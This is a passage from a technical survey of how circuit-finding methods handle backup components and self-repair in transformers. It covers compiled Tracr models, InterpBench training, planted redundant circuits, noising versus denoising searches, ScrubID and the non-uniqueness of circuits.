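*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reported that its method, which learns which edges to keep, also recovered the circuits of two compiled models. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether known circuits have the properties of an ideal circuit. Compiled circuits fitted these properties better than circuits that researchers had found in trained models. One of the properties is that a circuit should contain no unnecessary parts. If "unnecessary"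 means that a part can be removed without loss, a circuit with a backup could fail this test. The compiled circuits had no backups, so they avoided this problem.

### Why a perfect score says little about self-repair

Neither standard program computes any variable twice. In the x-proportion model, every answer becomes 0 if we zero the MLP that computes `is_x`, the head that computes `frac_prevs`, or both. If we count complete loss of the answer as 1, each single effect is 1 and the joint effect is also 1, so the excess is −1, as it was for y = pb. Growth is also negative, because the head has no effect once the MLP is zeroed.

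A method that assumes there are no backups, such as single ablation, will therefore get every component right on these models. We can still use the standard programs to test whether a correction reports redundancy where there is none, but not whether it finds redundancy that exists.

Suppose we ran ACDC on network A using zero ablation, with p and b both writing to the output. Deleting the edge from p to the output would not activate b, because b would still receive p's activation along another edge. ACDC would therefore keep p and drop b, which describes the intact network well but doesn't help us find b. On network B, ACDC would delete whichever duplicate it tested first and keep the other, so its result would depend on the order of testing. We could not detect this weakness using a program without duplicates.

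### Designing a compiled backup

We could plant a backup in the reversal program by adding a second head that fetches the same token, followed by an MLP that passes this token on only when the first head's output is missing. We calculated the scores below for this proposed design rather than measuring them in an experiment.

Here p is the original head and b is the second head. Tracr doesn't merge them, because it identifies expressions by their labels and never checks whether two of them compute the same thing. A second aggregation with its own label becomes a second head with its own directions in the residual stream, whereas using the first expression twice produces only one head. Because p and b depend on the same earlier variables, the compiler puts them in the same attention layer. The test must therefore ablate single heads, since ablating the whole layer would remove both p and its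 backup b.

The MLP is harder. The obvious RASP program is an elementwise operation on two variables that returns p's token if there is one and b's token otherwise. Tracr turns an operation like this into a lookup table over all pairs of values. The hidden unit for a pair has to stay off when only one of its two values is present, or it would switch on for other pairs too. If we zero either p or b, every pair is missing a value, so all the units stay off and the MLP outputs nothing. So the program describes a backup but compiles into y = pb, which needs both heads.

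The builder therefore has to set the weights of this MLP by hand. Tracr's intermediate language, Craft, helps with this because it gives every direction a name. Suppose that there are four equally common tokens. Let pᵢ and bᵢ be what the two heads write in the direction for token i, and let P be the sum of the four pᵢ. Head p writes straight into the output directions. A presence gate then adds, in each direction i,

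2 × max(0, bᵢ − P − ½).

While p is working, P is 1 and the gate adds nothing. When p is zeroed, P is 0 and the gate adds 2 × ½ = 1 in the direction of the token that b fetched. This fully restores the answer.

Alternatively, a comparison gate adds max(0, bᵢ − pᵢ). It activates whenever b writes more than p in some direction, so it also activates when p's output is present but wrong.

The score for both designs is the lead, which is the value in the right token's direction minus the largest value in any other direction. The lead is 1 in the intact model. The table shows how much the lead falls after each ablation and how much b grows once p is removed, with sizes again measured as squares. For resample ablation, the other input has a different token at the relevant position, and both heads receive the same wrong token.

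| Gate and ablation | p alone | b alone | Both | Growth of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence gate, zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Presence gate, mean | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Presence gate, resample | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Comparison gate, zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Comparison gate, mean | ¼ | ¼ | 1 | ½ |
| Comparison gate, resample | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With the presence gate, only zero ablation triggers the repair. The average of p's four possible outputs has ¼ in each direction, and a resampled output is a single wrong token. Both add up to 1, so the gate stays shut. Conditional growth therefore finds b when we replace p's output with zeros, but misses it when we use the average or a resampled output. This isn't a failure of conditional growth, because the backup does not take over under those two ablations.

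The comparison gate reacts to all three, but it changes the kind of redundancy. Adding max(0, bᵢ − pᵢ) to pᵢ gives the larger of the two, so swapping p and b changes nothing. The heads are now always-on duplicates, and removing heads cannot show which one the builder meant as the primary. Under resample ablation, the redundancy also disappears from the scores. The wrong token from one head ties with the right token from the other, so ablating either head has an effect of 1, ablating both has an effect of 2, and the excess is 0.

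The backup heads of GPT-2 small took over after Wang and colleagues removed the name movers by mean ablation. A presence gate would not reproduce this, while a comparison gate would, but without the dormancy. A planted backup that resembles GPT-2's would need a gate between the two. Anyone who publishes such a model should state which ablations its backup responds to, since a method's score could otherwise depend more on the choice of ablation than on the method.

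### Further choices that would affect the scores

The proposed backup consists of two components, head b and the gate. A path-specific correction has to freeze the gate's MLP as well as b, just as it has to freeze the later component in the variant of network A where b always writes 1. With the presence gate and zero ablation, removing p raises the effects of both b and the gate from 0 to 1. The list of right answers should therefore include both. If it contains only b, correctly finding the gate counts as a false alarm.

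Splitting the backup also changes the Shapley values. The answer now survives if p is present, or if both b and the gate are. Of the six orders in which the three components can be restored, p restores the answer in four, and b and the gate in one each. Their values are therefore ⅔, ⅙ and ⅙, compared with ½ each for p and b in network A. p gets more credit, although its role is unchanged, because its backup has more parts that can be missing.

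Gradient scores depend on how steep the gate is. The presence gate is firmly shut in the intact model, so a small change in p doesn't open it. The ordinary gradient score of p is therefore 1, and GradDrop has no cancellation to correct. In network A, by contrast, b made up for any loss in p in exact proportion, so the ordinary gradient was 0. A benchmark should include gradual gates as well as hard ones, because gradient scores would seem unaffected by self-repair if all the gates were hard.

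A fair test also needs inert components. The layers that do nothing are too easy to recognize as inert, because they write nothing on any input. A head that writes something irrelevant is a better decoy, but the compiler works backwards from the output and leaves out whatever the output does not depend on. The decoy would be kept if the final operation took it as an input and ignored its value. However, if that operation is a lookup table over pairs, zeroing the decoy switches the output off, and the irrelevant head appears essential. It is safer to add the decoy by hand and have it write to directions that no later component reads.

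### What the compiled weights leave out

Even a well-designed compiled backup would operate in an unusually tidy model. A compiled model keeps each variable in its own directions, aligned with the coordinates of the residual stream, and most of its weights are zero. Lindner and colleagues warn that an interpretability tool could exploit this tidiness. Trained models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap (superposition). A gate in such a model would read p's output mixed with traces of other variables, so its input would rarely be exactly 0 or 1. The backup would therefore be slightly active in the intact model and would not fully compensate after an ablation.

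RASP programs also produce a definite value at each position, whereas language models produce probabilities. Lindner and colleagues point out that components of real circuits often just raise or lower the probability of certain tokens, which RASP can't express. The late MLP layers in the Hydra experiments worked this way, suppressing the preferred token less after an ablation, so compiled programs are poorly suited to studying that form of self-repair.

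Tracr removes layer normalisation too. In a trained transformer, this step rescales the residual vector to a standard length before each layer reads it, which can cause some repair without any backup. Suppose two components write perpendicular vectors of lengths 3 and 4. Their sum has length 5, so after rescaling to length 1 they contribute 0.6 and 0.8. If we remove the larger one, the other's contribution rises from 0.6 to 1, even though its output has not changed. We cannot use a compiled model without normalisation to test whether a correction distinguishes this effect from a backup.

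Lindner and colleagues made their models less tidy by compressing them. They froze the original weights and trained a single matrix that maps the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The training penalised differences from the original model in the final output and in each layer's output. The x-proportion model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. Compressing it to 8 dimensions dropped the directions for the tokens a, b and c, which the task does not need, and partly merged `is_x` with the direction for the token "x", which carries the same information.

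A compressed model may no longer follow its program. A compressed sorting model reached almost perfect accuracy, but the similarity between its layer outputs and the original model's stayed around 0.8, where 1 would be a match. It appeared to store each token's target position as a single number instead of using a separate direction for each position. Lindner and colleagues accept that the compiler's labels are then no longer an exact record of what the model does.

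A planted backup would be especially vulnerable to this. While the primary works, a dormant backup doesn't affect the output, so the penalty on the output does nothing to preserve it. Only the penalty on the layer outputs does, and when there are few dimensions, the backup could be among the first components lost. The compressed model would be just as accurate without it, so a tester would have to ablate the primary again after compression to see whether the backup still worked, or include ablated runs in the training so that losing the backup was penalized. InterpBench also uses training with interventions to put known circuits into ordinary transformers.

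## Transformers trained to contain a given circuit

A compressed compiled model can lose a dormant backup because its training compares only intact runs. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2021) introduced interchange intervention training (IIT), which also compares runs in which the trainer has changed a component.

The method requires a high-level model, which is a small program that describes the intended circuit, and a mapping from each of the program's variables to a part of the network. Each training step uses two inputs, a base and a source. The trainer runs the high-level model on the base, but sets one variable to the value it has on the source. The trainer then runs the network on the base and replaces the activation of the matching component with its activation on the source. This swap is a resample ablation. The high-level model's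 output is the target for the network's output, and the loss measures the difference between them. If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the network responds to each of these swaps exactly as the high-level model does.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are true. It has two hidden units, h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1. The network gives the right answer for all four inputs, but h₁ is supposed to carry x₁ and h₂ to carry x₂. If we take h₁ from the input (true, false), where it is 0.45, and h₂ from (false, true), where it is 0.5, the sum is 0.95. The network then answers "false", although both intended values are true. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail this way, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%. A single IIT update changed the weights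 enough for all 32 to succeed.

### The strict term in InterpBench

IIT swaps only the components that the mapping mentions. The others are free to do part of the work, and the known circuit is then incomplete. To prevent this, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, developed a strict version, SIIT, with three loss terms:

- The behaviour loss compares the intact network's output with the correct output.
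- The IIT loss swaps a mapped component and compares the output with that of the high-level model after the same swap.
- The strictness loss swaps an unmapped component and compares the output with the correct output for the base input, which the swap should leave unchanged.

Gupta and colleagues used SIIT to build 86 small transformers, 85 of them from programs compiled with Tracr. Each attention head in the compiled model maps to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new one. The new models have up to four heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two, which leaves spare heads to serve as decoys. They trained the 16 main models until swapping activations in either mapped or unmapped parts gave the right output every time on the validation data. Training usually took between one and eight hours on one graphics card.

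In the 16 models trained with the strict term, resample-ablating most unmapped components had no effect on the output, and the largest effect was a change in 9% of outputs. In models trained with IIT alone, ablating some unmapped components had much larger effects.

However, an unmapped component can still write the same vector on every input, because swapping a constant for itself changes nothing. Zero ablation removes that constant. In a program that subtracts the fraction of closing tokens from the fraction of opening ones, zeroing the median unmapped component changed 75% of the outputs, while mean ablation of the same components changed none. Tests of a correction on these models should therefore avoid zero ablation, which would make many of the decoys appear to matter.

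### Realism and the scores of discovery methods

Gupta and colleagues checked realism in two ways. They first compared the distribution of weights in one MLP layer across different models of the x-proportion program. The divergence from an ordinarily trained transformer was 6.87 for the compiled model and 0.16 for the SIIT model, where 0 means identical distributions. They then ran ACDC, the edge-deleting method described earlier, at a range of thresholds, mean-ablated the components it rejected and recorded the accuracy. Across five tasks, the accuracies of SIIT models had a correlation of 0.80 with those of ordinary models, compared with 0.57 for compiled models. IIT without the strict term did slightly better on both checks (0.12 and 0.86), though Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to interpret.

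Neither check measures self-repair, so the models could have realistic weights and still respond to ablation differently from an ordinary model. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that the models made from compiled programs inherit Tracr's architecture, which has no layer normalisation. These models therefore cannot show repair through layer normalisation.

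The benchmark was first used to compare how well five circuit-finding methods ranked the edges of the 16 main models. ACDC did best, though its lead over edge attribution patching with integrated gradients was not statistically significant. That method estimates the effect of each edge from gradients averaged over several points. Plain edge attribution patching, which uses the gradient at one point, did badly. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen score from the plain method about 91% of the time.

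Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the SIIT models and suggest that training to 100% accuracy may have caused them. Such small gradients would be a problem for testing GradDrop, which also relies on gradients. It could fail on a planted backup in an SIIT model because the gradients are small, and the tester might wrongly blame the backup.

The ranking also depends on how one computes the ROC-AUC. Tan and colleagues reran the five methods on 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench. The integrated-gradient method had the highest median when they scored circuits at ten fixed sizes, following the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025). When they used all available thresholds, ACDC came first with 0.979, and the next-best method scored 0.975. But when ACDC was limited to the number of edges in the true circuit (about 6% of all edges in the median model), it found a median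 of only 56% of the true edges.

### What the training does to unplanned backups

None of these five methods is a correction for self-repair. To test corrections on these models, we need to know what redundancy the training allows. Suppose the high-level model has one variable, which is 1 if some fact is true of the input and 0 otherwise, and the model outputs that variable's value. In the network, component p carries this value, and an unmapped component u might learn to back p up.

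Two of the loss terms penalise u if it is an always-on duplicate. When the trainer switches p off on an input where the fact is true, the high-level model outputs 0 but u keeps the network's output at 1, and the mismatch adds to the IIT loss. When the trainer gives u the value 1 on an input where the fact is false, the network's output becomes 1, which adds to the strictness loss.

A dormant backup writes 0 on every intact input, so swapping its value between inputs replaces 0 with 0, and the strictness loss can't detect it. The IIT loss can, because switching p off activates u, which restores an answer that should be lost in the high-level model. So SIIT discourages unplanned backups, but it discourages dormant ones through the ordinary IIT loss rather than the strictness loss.

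All three losses would miss two kinds of backup. One activates only when p writes nothing, like the presence gate proposed for the reversal program, which stays shut under resample ablation. The other activates only when two primaries fail together, and the trainer swaps only one mapped component at a time. The second kind is a concern because Wang and colleagues found GPT-2's backups by removing three name movers at once. The losses reward neither kind, so they may never arise, but a tester who needs a model without backups should still ablate the primaries together to check for them.

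In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) raise a related worry about swapping one unmapped component at a time. They speculate that two spare heads could both copy the work of a mapped head, while a later MLP ignores whichever spare head the trainer has changed. A majority vote among the three heads would satisfy the strict term but not the IIT loss, because the two spare heads would also outvote the mapped head when the trainer swapped it. To satisfy both, the network would need a more elaborate scheme.

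Their remedy is to include each unmapped component in the swap with 50% probability, so several often change together. Gupta and colleagues adopted this for the 69 models they added later, specifically to discourage backup behaviour. It helps against duplicates among the unmapped components. But p stays intact during these swaps, so a dormant backup to p still writes nothing and isn't penalised.

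The 16 main models were tested only with single swaps, but the spare components in some of them matter jointly. In the model for a program that abbreviates tokens, mean-ablating any one unmapped component changed essentially no outputs, but mean-ablating all of them reduced accuracy to 74%. The models for two other programs kept 100% accuracy under the same joint ablation. Gupta and colleagues attribute such drops to activations unlike any that occurred in training. Duplicates among the spare heads could also cause them, as could many small shifts that together change the top answer. Repeating the test and measuring logits would at least show whether the individual effects add up to the joint one.

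### Does any InterpBench model have a planned backup?

The model trained on indirect object identification is the obvious candidate, because that is the task for which GPT-2 has backup name movers. The model has 6 layers of 4 heads, and its high-level model is a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' circuit. One node finds the first position of a repeated name, another passes this position on, and a name mover raises the logits of all names except the repeated one. The high-level model has only one name mover and no backup for it.

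This model cannot even serve as a clean example of a circuit without redundancy. Each high-level node maps to a whole layer, so every swap changes all four heads in the name-mover layer together, and those heads could back one another up without increasing the loss. If a correction indicated a backup among them, the tester would have no known correct answer to check it against.

The other 85 models perform tasks such as reversing a sequence, counting tokens or squaring each number, and their descriptions mention no duplicated steps. A program might still compute something twice by accident, since GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs and Tracr does not merge duplicates that have separate labels. But an accidental duplicate is of little use as a test if it isn't labeled as a backup.

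### Planting an OR of two components

To plant a backup, the builder has to include it in the high-level model. The simplest such model has two variables that record the same fact, and it outputs 1 if either variable is 1. Let p and b be the components mapped to these two variables.

Swapping one component at a time works well for this always-on pair because it exposes a missing copy. If training neglected b and produced a network that uses only p, the network would fail two of the eight possible single swaps. Switching p off on an input where the fact is true would give 0 instead of the required 1, as would switching b on where the fact is false. Swapping p and b together would not expose the problem, because the correct output is then the source's answer, which p can supply alone.

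For a dormant backup, the high-level model needs a second variable that is 1 only if the fact is true and the first variable is 0. This second variable is 0 on every intact input, so swapping the value of b, the component mapped to it, between intact inputs always replaces 0 with 0. Switching off p, the component mapped to the first variable, still shows whether something takes over, but not whether b does. An unmapped component u could therefore act as the backup while b does nothing, and every loss would be zero. The tester would then mark a method wrong for correctly identifying u as the backup.

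The joint swap is essential here. The trainer takes the values of both p and b from an input where the fact is false and inserts them into a run on an input where it is true. The high-level model outputs 0, because both of its variables are 0. If u is the real backup, the network outputs 1, and the mismatch raises the loss.

The reversal program is harder still, because if both heads fetch a token on every input, a swap never leaves p empty. If the backup is supposed to respond only to a missing token, a network that ignores b passes all the single and joint swaps. The trainer would have to add runs with p set to zero and require the original answer. To ensure that the answer comes from b, other runs should set p to zero, give b a token from a different input, and require that token as the output. The library *pyvene* (2024) supports training with interventions and can swap several components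 in one run, so a builder would not have to write all of this from scratch.

### The cost of more models

Tan and colleagues' attempt to extend InterpBench gives some idea of how often SIIT fails. They wanted more examples to train a graph neural network, which takes a graph as input, to predict which edges belong to a circuit. They started with 30 programs from TracrBench, trained a transformer on each compiled program, and checked whether the saved model reproduced the program's behaviour on new inputs. One program did not compile within the time limit and 21 of the trained models failed the check, which left 8 for the benchmark.

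At that rate, ten usable models would take about 38 attempts. This would require modest compute if each attempt took the one to eight hours that Gupta and colleagues report, but someone would have to inspect or retrain many failed models. The rate may be unusually low because Gupta and colleagues had already trained models on 59 TracrBench programs, which may have included the easier ones.

The figure also covers only ordinary behaviour, which a model can reproduce even after losing its dormant backup. A redundant model would have to pass the same check and then the single and joint interventions, so we should expect fewer successes from the same starting programs. Adding a backup to a program that SIIT can already handle would take less work. Sequence reversal is a good choice, since Gupta and colleagues trained a model to do it with 100% accuracy, and more than 99.9% of swaps gave the right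 output.

A builder should also vary the circuits. Tan and colleagues excluded 48 InterpBench models because their circuits were identical, at the level used for scoring, to those of 8 other models that were kept. Squaring, doubling and negating each number are different tasks, but adding the same kind of backup to models of all three would mean testing a correction on much the same circuit.

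## Duplicated subcircuits with more than one right answer

A planted circuit can have more than one correct description. In network B, either of the two always-on duplicates could count as the whole circuit. Most circuit-finding methods look for the smallest part of a model that reproduces its behaviour, so they keep one duplicate and drop the other. Whoever scores the test has to decide whether leaving out the second duplicate is a mistake.

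*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with two identical parallel paths that meet at an OR gate. It calls a circuit faithful if the model's output hardly changes when we ablate everything outside the circuit, and complete if the model loses the behaviour when we ablate the circuit. Each path is faithful on its own, but neither is complete, because ablating one leaves the other working.

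### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues describe a circuit as a combination of gates, in which several senders write to one receiver. In an AND gate, the receiver affects the output only if all its senders are active. In an OR gate, one active sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, each sender adds its own share.

Researchers can test a sender by noising or denoising. Noising runs the model on the original (clean) input and replaces the sender's activation with its value on a corrupted input. Ablating one component of an intact model is a form of noising. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted input and restores the sender's clean activation.

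To compare the two, Chen and colleagues built a one-layer model in which two attention heads, A1 and A2, write to a single activation function. Each head writes 1 in the clean state and 0 in the corrupted state, except that A2 writes 1.5 instead of 1 in the ADDER version. If x is the sum of what the heads write, the output is max(0, x − 1) for AND, 1 − max(0, 1 − x) for OR, and max(0, x) for ADDER. The OR formula equals min(1, x), so the OR version is network B.

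| | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both heads clean | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Output with A1 corrupted | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Output with A2 corrupted | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with both corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of noising A1, A2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1.5 |
| Effect of denoising A1, A2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1.5 |

Noising misses the OR gate because the other head is still active, and denoising misses the AND gate because the other head is still corrupted. Both methods detect the ADDER gate.

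In this model, denoising a head measures that head's effect when the other head is ablated. The denoising effect minus the noising effect therefore equals the effect of ablating both heads minus the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone. This difference is 1 for OR, −1 for AND and 0 for ADDER.

Denoising gives every always-on duplicate full credit, however many there are, and the analyst doesn't need to name any primaries first. With three interchangeable copies, ablating any two leaves the output unchanged, but restoring any one to a fully corrupted network raises the output from 0 to 1. In network B, the output is flat while both components are active, but once both are at 0 it rises in step with either of them, so the analyst can find the pair with a gradient computed on the corrupted run.

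Denoising can miss a dormant backup. In network A, b writes 0 on the clean run because p is present. If we start with everything at 0, restoring b's clean activation therefore changes nothing, while restoring p raises the output to 1. Denoising finds the primary, p, but not its backup, b. In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues found that the three name movers reach the output through an ADDER gate, although the backup name movers can largely replace them.

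### Searching in both directions

Because noising and denoising miss different gates, Chen and colleagues combine them. They search for a circuit, below a chosen size, that minimizes the sum of two distances. The first is between the model's clean output and its output when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. The second is between the model's corrupted output and its output when everything outside the circuit is clean.

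They adapted three existing methods to this goal:

- ACDC computes the effects of noising and denoising each edge, and deletes the edge if their sum is below the threshold.
- Edge attribution patching adds a gradient estimate from the clean run to one from the corrupted run.
- Edge Pruning learns one set of edge weights for noising and another for denoising, then averages them. Learning a single set for both goals made the gradients interfere.

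The combination at most doubles the cost of the original method.

Chen and colleagues also use the two searches to label the gates. An edge that appears only in the noising circuit belongs to an AND gate, an edge that appears only in the denoising circuit belongs to an OR gate, and an edge in both belongs to an ADDER gate. The labels depend on the relative sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it includes ADDER edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and these are mislabeled as AND. In tests on GPT-2 small, the labels were most consistent when the noising circuit had 1.03 to 1.12 times as many edges as the denoising circuit, so the researchers used circuits of equal size.

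The two-head model is their only test with known gates. With noising, all three methods found both heads of the AND and ADDER gates. In the OR gate, ACDC and Edge Pruning found one head, and edge attribution patching found neither. Which head ACDC found depended on its search order, and which head Edge Pruning found depended on the starting values of its weights. With denoising, all three found both heads of the OR and ADDER gates. In the AND gate, ACDC and Edge Pruning found one head, and edge attribution patching found neither.

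Chen and colleagues report no result for the combined search on this model, but the table suggests one. Each head of the OR gate has a noising effect of 0 and a denoising effect of 1, and the values are reversed for the AND gate. The two effects sum to at least 1 for every head, so the combined search should keep both heads of all three gates.

The labels are less reliable. If ACDC's noising search on the OR gate keeps only A2 while its denoising search keeps both heads, the rule labels A1 OR but A2 ADDER, because A2 appears in both circuits. With eight copies, it would label seven OR and one ADDER. Edge attribution patching avoids this error because its noising search finds no OR edges.

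### Gates that both searches miss

Combining the two searches also fails if each copy has parts that only work together. Suppose the output is 1 if a1 and a2 are both active, or if b1 and b2 are both active. Noising any one part has no effect, because the other copy still works. Denoising any one part also has no effect, because its partner is still corrupted. All four parts therefore score 0 in both searches, the same as an inert component.

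ACDC does a little better here because it leaves each part it rejects in the changed state. If it tests the parts in the order a1, a2, b1, b2, noising finds b1 and b2, and denoising finds a2 and b2. Neither finds a1, and the rule gives a2, b1 and b2 three different labels. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a greedy search can miss OR gates beneath AND gates. Any planted duplicate with more than one part could cause this problem, so a test that uses only single heads as copies would make the method look better than it is.

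Chen and colleagues name XOR as another gate that their rule cannot identify. An XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one sender is active. Changing one sender changes the output whether both start active or both start corrupted, so the rule labels the gate an ADDER. Joint ablation can distinguish the two. With both senders active, removing either one raises the XOR output from 0 to 1, but removing both leaves it at 0, so the excess is 2, compared with 0 for an ADDER.

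### The combined search on GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues also tried the combined search on GPT-2 small, with indirect object identification and two other tasks. To measure completeness, they removed each circuit from the model and recorded the accuracy that remained, so a lower number means a more complete circuit. These are the results for indirect object identification with circuits of 1,000 edges:

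| Method | Noising | Denoising | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Edge attribution patching gains the most, as we would expect, since it finds no OR edges by noising. Most of the improvement comes from denoising. The combined search adds little further improvement, but its circuits are about as faithful as those found by noising, while circuits found by denoising alone are much less faithful.

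The combined search also gave more repeatable circuits. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair differed. With ACDC, at 1,000 edges on the same task, pairs found by noising alone differed on about 22 more edges than pairs found by the combined search. With Edge Pruning, they differed on about 90 more. This fits the toy result, where both methods choose arbitrarily which half of an OR gate to keep.

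Their check of the labels on GPT-2 small is only partly independent of how they assigned those labels. For the OR gates in their example, the receiver's effect on the output was 0.28 with both edges, 0.27 with either edge and 0 with neither. But they had put edges in the OR group because noising them one at a time made little difference, so the similarity of 0.28 and 0.27 was almost guaranteed, and only the fall to 0 is new information. Most OR edges that share a receiver come from heads with the same known function, which is somewhat better evidence that these edges are interchangeable.

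### ScrubID

*ScrubID* (Uyar, 2026) varied the number of planted copies. It presents a method for checking whether a circuit is the only explanation of a behaviour, along with a synthetic test suite. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, hosted on a personal website, so its results need more caution than those of a reviewed paper.

The suite has three templates. One computes the XOR of two inputs, one checks whether one number is larger than another, and one predicts the token B after the sequence A B A. Each template comes with 1, 2, 4 or 8 copies of the subcircuit that performs its computation. Uyar generated 200 instances for each combination of template and number of copies, or 2,400 in total. The networks are small graphs of labelled nodes, so the suite tests methods for scoring circuits more than methods for finding them in a realistic transformer.

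For each circuit in a list of candidates, *ScrubID* replaces the activations of all nodes outside the circuit with their values on a different input. A candidate counts as faithful if this changes the output by no more than 10% of its usual size on average. *ScrubID* then keeps the smallest faithful candidates and measures how much they disagree.

The difference between two circuits is the number of nodes that appear in only one of them, divided by the number that appear in at least one. The redundancy ratio is the largest difference between any two of the smallest faithful circuits, or 0 if there is only one such circuit.

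For all three templates, the ratio was 0 with one copy and 0.67 with 2, 4 or 8 copies. Uyar's example for the XOR template shows why. One circuit consists of the final node, where the copies meet, and the first copy. The other consists of the final node and the second copy. They share one node out of three, so the ratio is 1 − ⅓ = ⅔. Adding more copies creates more pairs of circuits, but every pair still shares one node out of three. The ratio can therefore be used to tell whether a subcircuit is duplicated, but not how many copies there are.

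The score also depends on the size of the rest of the circuit. If each copy has k nodes and the circuits share s others, the ratio is 2k/(s + 2k). A circuit with ten shared nodes and one duplicated node would score 2/12, or about 0.17. This is below Uyar's threshold of 0.20, so *ScrubID* would pass the circuit as unique even though it has a perfect duplicate. A backup head in a large circuit could easily go unnoticed this way.

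The contradiction coefficient, another of *ScrubID*'s measures, comes closer to counting the copies. It is the share of nodes that are necessary in some of the smallest circuits but not in others. The shared node is necessary in all of them and each copy in only one, so the coefficient should be r/(r + 1) for r copies. Uyar reports 0.67 for two copies and 0.80 for four, as predicted. For eight copies, the formula gives 0.89, but Uyar reports 0.82, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 0.83. The formula gives 0.80 for four copies and 0.83 for five, so the search probably found only four or five of the eight.

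Repeating the search is no substitute for either measure, because it can return the same circuit every time even when there are several right answers. Uyar ran the search five times on each network and compared the selected circuits. With two or four copies, the runs agreed perfectly because *ScrubID* breaks ties by the alphabetical order of the node names, so it selected the same copy each time.

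### Are the planted copies really substitutes?

Uyar writes that the copies in the XOR template meet at a node that takes their mean, which Chen and colleagues would call an ADDER gate. If they do, the copies should not be substitutes for each other, just as the two components of network C are not.

If a circuit keeps one of two copies and replaces the other with its value on an input that has the opposite answer, an ordinary mean of the two would move halfway to the wrong answer. With eight copies, the one kept would supply only an eighth of the output. A circuit that keeps only one copy should therefore fail the 10% limit, yet both circuits in Uyar's example have an error of exactly 0.

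The final node might keep its clean value during the test, which would explain the perfect score. But then the node would be a faithful circuit by itself, and the copies would not be necessary, as Uyar's results say they are. The final node could instead take the mean of only the copies in the circuit. This would fit all the numbers and make the copies true substitutes, but the template's description doesn't mention it.

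The difference affects how we grade a correction for self-repair. A method that reports no redundancy is right if the final node takes an ordinary mean, since joint ablation should then find no excess, but wrong if the copies are substitutes. A builder can tell which case applies by removing each copy in turn and checking whether the output stays the same, and should publish the result with the network.

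### The same measures on GPT-2 small

Uyar also applied *ScrubID* to GPT-2 small, which has 156 components (heads and MLP layers). The smallest faithful circuits for indirect object identification had 124 components and a redundancy ratio of 0.36. For the task of continuing A B A with B, they had about 93 components and a ratio of 0.59. Uyar treats the first result as a warning and the second as a failure.

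These ratios are close to what chance would produce. Two random sets of 124 components out of 156 would share about 99 and have a ratio of about 0.34. Two random sets of 93 would have a ratio of about 0.58. The agreement between repeated searches was also near the chance level, at 0.68 for the first task and 0.41 for the second, compared with about 0.66 and 0.42 for random sets.

The circuits probably differ mainly in components that hardly matter to the task, which a search can include or leave out freely. Duplicates would also produce different circuits, but they would raise the contradiction coefficient, because each copy would be necessary in the circuit that contains it. The coefficient was only 0.10 for indirect object identification and 0.01 for the other task. A redundancy ratio from a trained model therefore needs a comparison with random circuits of the same size before it can count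 as evidence of backups.

### Valid circuits that nobody planted

Ordinary training can also produce several valid circuits for the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every possible explanation. For XOR, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations, meaning ways to read its activations as logical steps. When they instead started from candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that implemented them, they found 159 perfect matches. These numbers grew with the size of the network, and choosing the sparsest explanation did not narrow the options to one.

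The 85 circuits are not 85 separate copies, because a few duplicates can produce many faithful circuits. With eight interchangeable copies, any non-empty set of them is faithful, which makes 255 circuits, only eight of which are as small as possible. If a task has three steps and two interchangeable components for each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 smallest circuits but only six components. Counting valid circuits therefore does not give the number of backups.

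Méloux's result also affects the choice of test network. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports that networks with wider hidden layers have many more equivalent circuits, and that training methods meant to make networks sparse are only weakly associated with a unique circuit. Trained networks with spare components, such as those in InterpBench, may therefore have valid circuits besides the planted one. The builder can rule this out in a very small network by listing every valid circuit, but has to rely on joint ablations of the spare components in a larger one.

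In language models, researchers can only sample the possible circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy a token from earlier in the text, but they varied how common the tokens were. The circuits had different edges but did the same computation. For example, edges that ACDC had found only for rare tokens also improved performance on common ones. The researchers conclude that such a search returns one circuit from a set of interchangeable ones.

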